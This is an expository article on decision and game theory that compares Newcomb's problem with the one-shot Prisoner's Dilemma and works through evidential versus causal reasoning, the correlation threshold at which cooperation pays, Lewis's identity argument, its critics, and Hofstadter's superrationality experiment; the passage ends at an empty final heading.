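# Cooperation between agents who can partly predict each other: Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and equilibrium concepts

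## What are the two problems, and what is an imperfectly transparent agent?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. In one of its games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by refusing to help the other, but both would do better if both helped than if both refused. The textbook conclusion is that rational players who meet only once will refuse. Newcomb's problem belongs to decision theory, which asks how one person should choose under uncertainty. In this problem, a good predictor has already predicted what the person will choose. Together, the two problems raise the question of whether rational players still refuse when each can partly predict what the other will do.

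The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) follows the usual account in crediting the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, each gets a token sentence on a lesser charge.

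### The running game

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma whose arithmetic is easier to follow. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b, while a player who defects loses and gives nothing. With c = 1 and b = 3, two cooperators get 3 − 1 = 2 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. This game is the running example for everything that follows. In each cell, the first number is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

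| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers stand for everything the players care about. Someone who felt bad about exploiting a cooperator would have a number lower than 3 in that cell, and might not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defecting is better by exactly 1 in both cases, because it avoids the cost of cooperating. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it yields more whatever the other player does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs to follow this argument, and need not assume that the other is rational.

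A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only cell of the table that qualifies. A player who switches from it alone drops from 0 to −1. If both cooperate, either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting. Randomising adds no further equilibrium, since a player who cooperates with any positive probability gains by shifting that probability to defection.

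Repeated play, a reputation to protect or an enforceable contract can make cooperation worthwhile, but each changes the game by adding later rounds or altering the payoffs. The question here is about a single play of the game in the table.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up the other puzzle, Newcomb's problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969.

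A person faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because a predictor who expects a coin toss leaves the opaque box empty. The person knows all of this.

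| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick set out the two sides as a guest author in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*. The case for one box is that people who take only the opaque box almost certainly find $1 million in it, while people who take both almost certainly find it empty. The case for both is that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Nozick thought it should make no difference if somebody had been looking into the opaque box from the far side for a week.

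According to Nozick, two-boxers expect the predictor to have foreseen their choice, so they fully expect to leave with only $1,000, but they still think that taking both boxes is better. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to the magazine with a solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both. In a 2020 survey that the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

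### Two ways to compute an expected value

Both camps say a person should pick the act with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities: how likely is the million, given that I take one box? It recommends the act that would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99%, and the sums are then short:

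- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by what it would cause and ignores what it is merely evidence of. Taking a box has no effect on a prediction made yesterday, so the probability p that the million is there must be the same whether the agent takes one box or both. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The second figure is $1,000 larger for every value of p, so the predictor's 99% accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

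EDT maximises E(V | act = a), the expectation of the value V given the act, and CDT maximises E(V | do(act = a)). The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To apply it, one sets the act to a and recomputes only what the arrows lead to from there. They do not lead from the act to the prediction, so the prediction's probability does not change.

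Two examples show why someone might want the more complicated rule. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. *Given that* she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But *if she were* to pick it up, with things as they actually are, she would just be $99 poorer. The second thought seems the right guide to action. In Nozick's example, a man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing academia would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since who his father was is already settled.

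One-boxers have two replies. The first is that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* summarizes it, that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The second, more interesting reply is that Newcomb's problem differs from the gene case because the predictor works out what the agent will decide, while a gene does not. Yudkowsky and Soares build a third decision theory on this difference, one that recommends taking one box but does not tell the scholar to give up his studies. Their reply shows at least that Nozick's case cannot settle the matter alone. Nozick conceded something close to this, writing that nobody can force a decision in a hard case just by pointing to an easy one that resembles it.

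The same two calculations apply to the running game. Let P(C | C) be the probability that the other player cooperates given that I cooperate, and P(C | D) the probability that they cooperate given that I defect. For EDT, cooperating is worth 2 × P(C | C) − 1 × (1 − P(C | C)), which simplifies to 3 × P(C | C) − 1, and defecting is worth 3 × P(C | D). Against a perfect psychological twin, who always chooses as I do, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 0, so EDT recommends cooperating. CDT uses a single probability p in place of both, so cooperating is worth 3p − 1 and defecting is worth 3p, and CDT recommends defecting even against a twin. The philosopher David Lewis concluded that the two puzzles are really one. Real opponents match my choice less reliably than a perfect twin, and how reliable the match must be for EDT to recommend cooperating depends on the payoffs.

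### What both arguments hold fixed

In a well-known misuse of the dominance argument, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying can affect it. Comparing payoffs within a column of a payoff table makes sense only if the choice of row does not affect which column applies.

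Game theory builds that condition into its central definition. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would do better against what the player expects the others to do. Capraro and Halpern point out that this definition tacitly keeps those expectations the same when the player considers switching strategies. They replace the single belief with a family of beliefs, one for each switch the player might make. The old definition is the special case in which all these beliefs are the same.

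In the running game, whether a player should defect depends on whether the other player's choice would change too. If both players intend to cooperate and one considers defecting, that player would get 3 instead of 2 if the other still cooperated, but 0 if the other defected as well.

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014) explicitly compare Nash equilibrium to two-boxing, since Nash equilibrium reasoning holds the other player's strategy fixed just as a two-boxer holds the prediction fixed. They distinguish causal dependence from what they call counterfactual dependence. My move cannot causally affect an earlier prediction, but it may still be true that if I had moved differently, a good predictor would have foreseen that instead. They consider one-boxers and two-boxers equally rational, with opposite starting assumptions. A causal decision theorist will reject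 this view, because causal decision theory (CDT) holds that only the causal effects of a choice should guide it.

### Opaque, translucent, transparent

A player is opaque if others can tell nothing about what that player will do, transparent if they can tell everything, and translucent, or imperfectly transparent, if they can tell something but not everything.

Authors use "transparent" and "translucent" in slightly different ways. The moral philosopher David Gauthier, who brought the words into the debate, used them to describe how far others can see a person's intentions or settled dispositions. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2018) call players opaque to one another if a change of strategy by one has no effect on what the others choose, and translucent if a player believes that it might. Because translucency in this sense depends on the player's own belief,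 someone who wrongly thinks that others would notice a change will behave just like someone who is right.

Hardly anyone is at either extreme. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors, a game in which people have every reason to be unpredictable. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against human visitors and won 61% more often than it lost. The paper's example at the other end is a deterministic computer program whose source code the opponent knows, so the opponent can predict it perfectly, however it works inside.

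### Four ways to tie one choice to another

Translucency can come about in several ways, and they need different treatment.

People who reason alike tend to choose alike, even without any contact between them. Voting is an everyday example, and the reference site Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* rates it as perhaps the most realistic case of this kind. One vote hardly ever swings an election, but a voter who stays at home because of rain has evidence that many like-minded voters will do the same. The likeness can be nearly complete with software. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) observes that people routinely copy programs, so a program may well meet its own copy. None of this changes what CDT recommends, because one voter's staying at home does not cause anyone else to stay at home.

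When one agent can read another's character, the same disposition causes both the prediction and the later action. People rely on this when they lend money to someone who looks honest. The standard example, which Arbital includes in its list, is a driver who finds a stranger dying in the desert. The stranger promises to pay $1,000 on reaching town. The driver is very good at reading faces, and can see the stranger's disposition before deciding whether to give them a lift. That disposition later determines whether the stranger pays. Changing their mind in town cannot undo the lift, just as deciding at the last minute to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem cannot change what the boxes contain.

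Other players may also notice when an agent changes its mind. Poker players watch for tells, the small movements and betting habits that give away a hand or a plan. Halpern and Pass imagine two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Each firm has to discuss the decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. If one firm learns that the other has decided to sue, it can still sue in return. Because the switch itself causes this reaction, a causal decision theorist has as much reason to worry about it as anyone else.

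Finally, one side may be able to read the other's decision procedure line by line. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values street cleaning at 3 units per dollar in its own town and at nothing in the other's. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units of value. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000, so the funds are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each fund delegates the decision to software and publishes the code because its donors insist on seeing where the money will go, each program can read the other before any money moves. The code that one side writes then causally affects what the other side's program does, even though the programs play only once.

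## How reliable must mutual prediction be before cooperation pays?

Outside software, one player's choice rarely settles what the other will do. Evidential reasoning can still support cooperation between players who aren't near-identical, because a much weaker correlation between their choices can be enough. How weak it can be depends on the payoffs. The usual Newcomb story makes this easy to miss because its predictor is almost always right.

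### From a predictor to a fellow prisoner

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) describes a dilemma in which each prisoner may take a transparent box that holds $1,000. A prisoner who declines the box gets nothing for declining, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. Each prisoner therefore faces the same four possible payoffs as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis calls taking the $1,000 "ratting" because he considers it rational.

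My own position as one of the prisoners has three features. I can take or leave a thousand. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it. And I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand. Newcomb's problem has the same first two features, but there I get the million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis removes this difference by loosening the idea of a prediction:

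1. The prediction need not come first. The puzzle requires only that my choice cannot affect it, and a prediction made at the same time, or even later, can meet that requirement.
2. Nobody has to predict anything. A computer could run some process and send a pulse to a machine that puts the money in the box. It is enough that the result could have justified a prediction.
3. Simulation is a process of this kind. Someone could build a replica of me, put it in a replica of my situation and see whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus.
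4. The replica can be a poor one, since even a poor replica may carry some information about what I will do.
5. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as my fellow prisoner.

By the last step of Lewis's argument, the condition "I get my million if my replica leaves his thousand" has become "I get my million if you leave yours", which is the condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma. I am also a replica of you in the same sense, so Lewis concludes that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

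The running game fits this pattern exactly. With $1 in the transparent box and $3 in place of the million, two decliners get $3 each, two takers get $1 each, a lone taker gets $4 and a lone decliner gets $0. Subtracting $1 from every payoff leaves the differences between them unchanged and gives the familiar 2, 0, 3 and −1.

### The gap condition

The fourth step raises the question of how poor a replica can be. With b and c in place of the numbers, EDT's values for the two choices in the running game are:

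- Cooperate: b × P(C | C) − c
- Defect: b × P(C | D)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if b × [P(C | C) − P(C | D)] ≥ c. The difference in square brackets is the gap, g: how much likelier the other player is to cooperate given that I cooperate than given that I defect. The condition is therefore

**g × b ≥ c, or g ≥ c/b.**

With c = 1 and b = 3, the gap must be at least 1/3, and at exactly 1/3 EDT is indifferent. If 70% of cooperators meet a cooperator, at most about 37% of defectors can.

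The condition can be stated as a reliability if the other player's choice matches mine with the same probability, r, whichever choice I make. Then P(C | C) is r, P(C | D) is 1 − r, and the gap between them is 2r − 1. A gap of 1/3 corresponds to a reliability of 2/3.

Lewis states the same condition in a different form, using the average of two probabilities: that of a match given that I take the thousand, and that of a match given that I leave it. This average always equals (1 + g)/2. Evidential reasoning recommends leaving the thousand if the average exceeds (1 + c/b)/2, which is 0.5005 for a thousand and a million. A replica therefore needs to beat a coin toss by only a twentieth of a percentage point. The threshold rises if extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If a thousand dollars were worth a tenth as much to me as a million, it would be 0.55.

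*Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) contains two examples with very different thresholds. In the first, two prisoners serve nine years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Whatever the other does, confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence by one year and lengthens the other's by nine, so c is 1 and b is 9. The second is a Newcomb problem in which the opaque box holds at most $1,100.

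| Game | b | c | Gap needed | Symmetric reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, usual amounts | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Badici's prison sentences | 9 years | 1 year | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| Running game | 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Badici's Newcomb problem with a small prize | $1,100 | $1,000 | 0.909 | 0.9545 |

A single number is enough here because, in each of these games, defecting gains the same amount whatever the other player does. That isn't true of every Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a lone defector gets 5, mutual cooperators get 3, mutual defectors get 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting then gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and cooperating does at least as well on average if 3 × P(C | C) ≥ 1 + 4 × P(C | D). If defectors never meet cooperators, a gap of 1/3 between the two probabilities is enough. If defectors meet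 cooperators half the time, the gap must be 1/2, so cooperators must always meet cooperators.

### Why a good record can mislead

A prediction can be right most of the time and still give no reason to cooperate. If 90% of people defect in the running game whatever I do, the guess "defect" is 90% reliable, well above 2/3. But P(C | C) and P(C | D) are both 0.1, so the gap between them is zero. Cooperating is worth 3 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.7, and defecting is worth 0.3.

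Using Lewis's average avoids this mistake. The other player's choice matches mine with probability 0.9 if I defect but only 0.1 if I cooperate, so the average is 0.5, no better than chance. Similarly, a Newcomb predictor who expected everybody to take both boxes would be right about two-boxers but would leave every one-boxer with nothing.

A predictor that is right 90% of the time when it expects cooperation, and 90% of the time when it expects defection, can still leave too small a gap for cooperation to pay. Suppose it expects 980 of 1,000 players to cooperate and 20 to defect. Of the 980, 882 cooperate and 98 defect. Of the 20, 18 defect and 2 cooperate. The predictor therefore expected cooperation from 882 of the 884 cooperators (99.8%), but also from 98 of the 116 defectors (84.5%). If each player's partner cooperates exactly when the predictor expects that player to cooperate, the gap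 between cooperators' and defectors' chances of having a cooperative partner is only about 0.15. A player needs to know how the predictions vary with the choices, and the predictor's success rate may not be enough to work that out.

### Two players who predict each other

Lewis's fellow prisoner need not be trying to predict anybody. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had compared the two problems four years earlier using players who can predict each other. Brams describes the Prisoner's Dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem and extends the assumption of predictability from one player to both. The analysis uses an idea of John Ferejohn's, which is to label the columns by whether the prediction is correct. For the running game, with only my own payoffs shown, this gives:

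| | Other predicts me correctly | Other predicts me incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 0 | 3 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so the dominance argument no longer applies. If the prediction is correct with probability r, the expected payoff is 3r − 1 for cooperating and 3 − 3r for defecting. Cooperating is better when r is above 2/3, the same threshold as before.

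This table applies only if a player who foresees cooperation responds by cooperating. Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor follows such a rule, and the predictor has no money at stake. But a player in the running game who foresees my cooperation gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Brams treats one player as a leader and the other as a follower, and relates the result to metagame theory, in which players choose rules for responding to each other's strategies. Suppose the follower does whatever it expects the leader to do. If its predictions are perfect, the leader gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If they are imperfect, the leader's reason to cooperate depends on how well the follower predicts, and the leader's own skill at prediction doesn't matter.

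A causal decision theorist will not be persuaded by the new labels. If the other player is going to cooperate, I make their prediction correct by cooperating and incorrect by defecting. My choice of row therefore helps determine the column, so I cannot treat the column as fixed and use the same probability r for both rows.

### The causal reply

Suppose the other player's choice matches mine 90% of the time, so the gap is 0.8. Cooperators then average 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 and defectors average 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Cooperators average 1.4 more than defectors because they gain 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 by meeting cooperators more often and lose only 1 by cooperating.

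A CDT agent accepts all of these figures but does not count the 2.4 as a reason to cooperate, because its cooperating is only evidence that it has a cooperative partner and does not cause it to have one. A stronger correlation strengthens the evidence but does not add a causal effect.

Lewis holds that it is rational to defect however alike the two prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. He defends this view by arguing that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Some people had refused to draw any lesson from Newcomb's problem because they distrusted intuitions about such a far-fetched case. Lewis answers that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". If they are Newcomb problems, the conflict between causal and evidential reasoning is common too, and we can't ignore it just because the predictor is strange.

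Lewis's identity does not show whether one-boxers or two-boxers are right. It commits two-boxers to defecting against a near twin, but it also means that anyone who is sure near twins should cooperate has a reason to take one box. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma are the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepts, and finds neither evidential nor causal decision theory's answer to them obviously wrong. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepts the identity and agrees with causal decision theorists about a single play, but holds that taking one box is right if the problem repeats indefinitely, so that one-boxers' intuition is sound for the repeated game.

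Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis failed to follow his own argument to its conclusion. Leslie imagines an exact double in the other half of the universe who is certain to throw a stone if I throw one. If I want a bird killed there, I need only throw a stone in the right way here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done. This reply is strongest for exact copies. In the running game, EDT recommends cooperating once an opponent matches me slightly more than two-thirds of the time, but I cannot guarantee anything such an opponent does.

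### What players already know about themselves

One can also accept evidential reasoning but dispute the size of the gap. On this objection, which philosophers call the "tickle" defence, the probabilities in the formula should reflect everything I know when I choose, including things about my own inclinations that an onlooker doesn't know. Nozick's would-be scholar already feels drawn to academic life. That feeling, the tickle, is already evidence that he has the gene, and choosing the career gives him no further evidence.

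The argument began as a defence of EDT, because it explains why EDT need not tell him to take up baseball. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, it could undermine the evidential case for cooperating. Suppose half of people are warm and half are cold, and I know my partner shares my temperament. Warm people cooperate 90% of the time and cold people 10% of the time. Given our temperament, our choices are independent.

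Before I consult my feelings, my cooperating would be evidence that we are both warm. P(C | C) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and P(C | D) is 0.18. The gap is 0.64, nearly twice the minimum at which EDT recommends cooperating in the running game. If I then notice that I am warm, I know that my partner is too, and will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever I do. The gap falls to zero, and defecting is worth 2.7 against 1.7 for cooperating. If I find that I am cold instead, the gap is also zero, and defecting is worth 0.3 against −0.7, so EDT recommends defecting either way.

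Evidential decision theorists can answer that I may know my inclination without knowing how my deliberation will end. If the other player and I also think alike, the last steps of my reasoning may be evidence about the last steps of theirs. Suppose that in warm pairs both players cooperate 88% of the time, both defect 8% of the time, and only one cooperates in the remaining 4%. Each player still cooperates 90% of the time. But P(C | C) is now about 0.98 and P(C | D) is 0.2, so the gap is 0.78 even after I have noticed that I am warm.

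This answer is easy to give in Newcomb's problem, because the story can specify that the predictor is just as good with people who know their own inclinations. Nobody can specify that about a real opponent. The gap must still reach 1/3 after both players have taken into account what they know about themselves from introspection. A shared temperament may contribute little to that remaining gap if both players know their temperaments well, while a shared way of reasoning may contribute a great deal.

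Introspection may also have limits. If I were already certain that I would defect, I would have nothing left to decide. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a principle against circularity in choices, modelled on those that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to deal with logical paradoxes. It implies restrictions on predicting one's own choices, similar to ones that Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had proposed. If agents cannot predict their own choices while deliberating, the tickle defence cannot assume that they already know everything their choice would reveal.

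### Are they really the same problem?

Howard Sobel's 1985 objection to Lewis depends on why the players expect to choose alike. In Badici's account, Sobel considers cases in which a match is nearly certain. In such a Newcomb problem, the near-certainty must hold for each option separately, so that if I take one box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, and if I take both, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Sobel requires only that I am nearly certain we will do the same thing.

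I might be nearly certain that we will act alike only because I expect both of us to defect. Suppose I think there is a 99% chance that I will defect and, independently, a 99% chance that you will. The probability that we match is about 98%, but the chance that you cooperate is 1% whether I cooperate or defect. The gap between those two chances is zero, as it was when 90% of people defected whatever I did. Sobel concludes that some Prisoner's Dilemmas, such as the one between psychological twins, are Newcomb problems and others are not.

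Badici agrees that such cases exist but denies that they count against Lewis, whose replicas are people who reason alike, not people who merely end up doing the same thing. Lewis had also said in a footnote that if the players are too unlike each other, or the payoffs set the threshold too high, ratting is rational on every conception of rationality. He thinks one might still call this "non-problem" a version of Newcomb's problem, since it has the required structure.

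Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to define a Newcomb problem. Badici admits that anyone who includes a conflict between the two kinds of reasoning in the definition can reject or qualify Lewis's claim. On that stricter definition, the running game is a Newcomb problem for a player only if that player's gap is greater than 1/3, and Sobel is right that many Prisoner's Dilemmas are not Newcomb problems.

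Sobel later argued, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, that the converse also holds only in some cases. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Newcomb's problem fits only if the predictor prefers a correctly predicted one-boxer to a correctly predicted two-boxer, and a predictor who cares only about being right has no such preference.

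In 2013 José Luis Bermúdez made a more radical objection, which Badici also sets out. He argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the players know they are similar enough for each to serve as a simulation of the other. But players who know this cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently. With only two of the four outcomes left, he says, they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

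Céspedes (2013) defended Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas*. Badici replies that Lewis doesn't require a high degree of similarity, only some process whose result could support a prediction, even a weak one. Lewis's own threshold for reliability is 0.5005. The running game supports this, because at a reliability of 2/3 the players choose differently a third of the time, so all four cells remain possible.

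Bermúdez's argument has more force against near-perfect twins, but a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2015 collection in which Bermúdez returned to the subject, finds it unconvincing even there. On the standard analysis, rational players can reach only one cell, mutual defection, and nobody concludes from this that they have no game to play. The payoff table shows what would happen under each combination of choices, including choices the players are sure not to make.

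Bermúdez also argues that the two problems belong to different theories. A Prisoner's Dilemma is a *strategic* choice, in which each player's rational choice depends on what the other chooses. Newcomb's problem is *parametric*, because only one person chooses and the outcome otherwise depends on that person's surroundings. Bermúdez says the predictor practically knows what the person will do, does not really choose, and has no preferences over the outcomes. Badici answers that a reliable predictor can still be wrong, could have predicted otherwise, and presumably prefers to be right. That may be enough to make the predictor a player, but such a predictor still lacks a prisoner's temptation to exploit the other player. Lewis's argument holds despite this difference because it compares each prisoner's decision separately with Newcomb's problem, and for that comparison the other party's motives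 matter only through their effect on the probabilities.

### What the players have to believe

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a player who cooperates in the running game must believe that the other player is at least 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate if they themselves cooperate than if they defect. They must still believe this after introspection, but EDT can recommend acting on the belief even if it is false. They also need not believe that the other player is rational, since, as Lewis points out, two people may be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. For both players to cooperate on these grounds, each needs such a belief, and one may have it while the other does not.

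Giacomo Bonanno gives a related defence of cooperation in the 2015 collection. According to van Basshuysen's *Book review* (2017), a player's belief that the other will cooperate, conditional on the player's own cooperation, can rationalise cooperating. The review also reports Bermúdez's charge that Lewis repeats a fallacy found in arguments from symmetry, which rule out unequal choices and so replace the game with a different one. A player with a gap of 1/3 need only think unequal choices less likely than they would be by chance, and does not have to rule them out.

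A causal decision theorist can defect however likely they think the other player is to cooperate, and even if they agree that the two players are very similar. They need only believe that their choice has too little influence on the other player's. If it has some influence, CDT applies the same inequality to a different gap, the increase in the probability of the other's cooperation that cooperating would *cause*. In the running game, that increase would also have to be at least 1/3 for CDT to allow cooperation.

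In Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner has the predictor's record and can calculate the gap from it if the record shows separately how one-boxers and two-boxers fared. Two strangers who play a Prisoner's Dilemma once have no such record of each other, so they have to estimate the gap from whatever reasons they have to think they will decide alike.

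## Does shared rationality alone justify cooperation?

Two strangers who know nothing about each other's past choices may still know that they are both rational. If the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one rational answer, both will reach it, much as two good students who do the same sum get the same total. Howard (1988) uses this comparison in an argument for cooperating in a single play. If the argument is sound, the textbook conclusion that both should defect is wrong for players who know each other to be rational, which is the case textbooks assume.

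### The symmetry argument

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, published a form of the argument in 1966, and the philosopher Lawrence Davis published another in 1977. For the running game, it goes like this:

1. Both players are rational and know the payoffs. Each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
2. The players face exactly the same problem, and rationality fixes one answer to it.
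3. So both players will choose alike.
4. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 0.
5. So each player should cooperate.

Hofstadter gave the argument its best-known form in his June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, collected in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He compares the players to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, and both write 39. If the girl first gets 49 and then corrects her slip, she changes her mind about what the boy wrote, but she doesn't think his answer has changed too.

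Hofstadter thinks the same is true of a player who moves from defecting to cooperating. He would therefore cooperate even if the others' answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes. Someone who thinks "whatever they have done, I do better by defecting" assumes that the same reasoning did not influence the others.

He calls people who reason this way *superrational*. The definition is recursive, since superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. Each has to rely on the others to be rational, to rely on everyone to be rational, and so on.

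Step 4 leaves out the possibility that both players randomise, in which case they follow the same rule but may act differently. If each cooperates with probability p, each gains 3 with probability p and loses 1 with probability p, so each one's expected payoff is 2p. That is highest when p is 1, so superrational players in the running game cooperate. In other games they do better by randomising. Hofstadter imagines a trillionaire who offers twenty people a billion dollars on condition that exactly one of them sends a telegram. If all twenty reason alike and don't randomise, they send either twenty telegrams or none, and nobody wins. If each rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only when one particular face comes up, the chance of exactly one telegram is about 38%.

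### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter tested the idea with real money from the magazine. He sent the same letter to twenty friends and asked each to phone back with C or D, which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. He told the friends not to consult anyone and to try to win as much as possible for themselves, not to beat the others. He also told them that they were all about equally bright.

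Suppose k of the other nineteen cooperate. Cooperating then pays 3k dollars, and defecting pays 5k + (19 − k), or 4k + 19. Defecting therefore pays k + 19 dollars more, which is at least $19 whatever the others do. Yet everyone gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect.

Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated. Each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Even the defectors earned less than they would have if everyone had cooperated.

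The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem and wanted to cooperate, but decided that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single one. Martin Gardner said the problem was like Newcomb's and defected with a sigh. Among the cooperators, Chris Morgan tossed a coin, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, so he cared about more than the money. Hofstadter had hoped that most people would cooperate, and he complained that the few who did had the wrong reasons.

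Scott Buresh came closest to the symmetry argument. He found himself wanting to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate, which was close to the actual 30%. He then defected, having treated his inclinations, but not his final decision, as evidence about the others. The "tickle" defence would support him, because on that view his choice provided no further evidence about the others once he had taken his inclinations into account. Hofstadter objects that the others would make the same final calculation.

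One round with twenty friends can't settle what is rational, but it does show that step 3 was false of these people, who were clever and had read the same letter but still split 14 to 6. Hofstadter came to wish he had added a paragraph stressing that everyone was to rely on reason alone. But with these payoffs, the evidential case for cooperating required a friend to expect much more cooperation from the others if she cooperated than if she defected. A friend who expected 30% of the others to cooperate if she defected would have needed to expect about 73% to cooperate if she cooperated.

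The same column announced a lottery, so readers could see the argument before they entered. The prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries, and anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing the number on a postcard. Hofstadter guessed that 10,000 people had read him carefully. Their best common policy was for each to roll a die with about 6,667 faces and enter once if one chosen face came up, which would have given an expected prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people replied. Thirty-three of them entered a million times and fourteen entered a googolplex of times, and these few were enough to reduce the prize to nothing. Readers who rolled the die and lost had no reason to write in, so the replies don't show how many people followed the argument.

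### What players will do and what they could do

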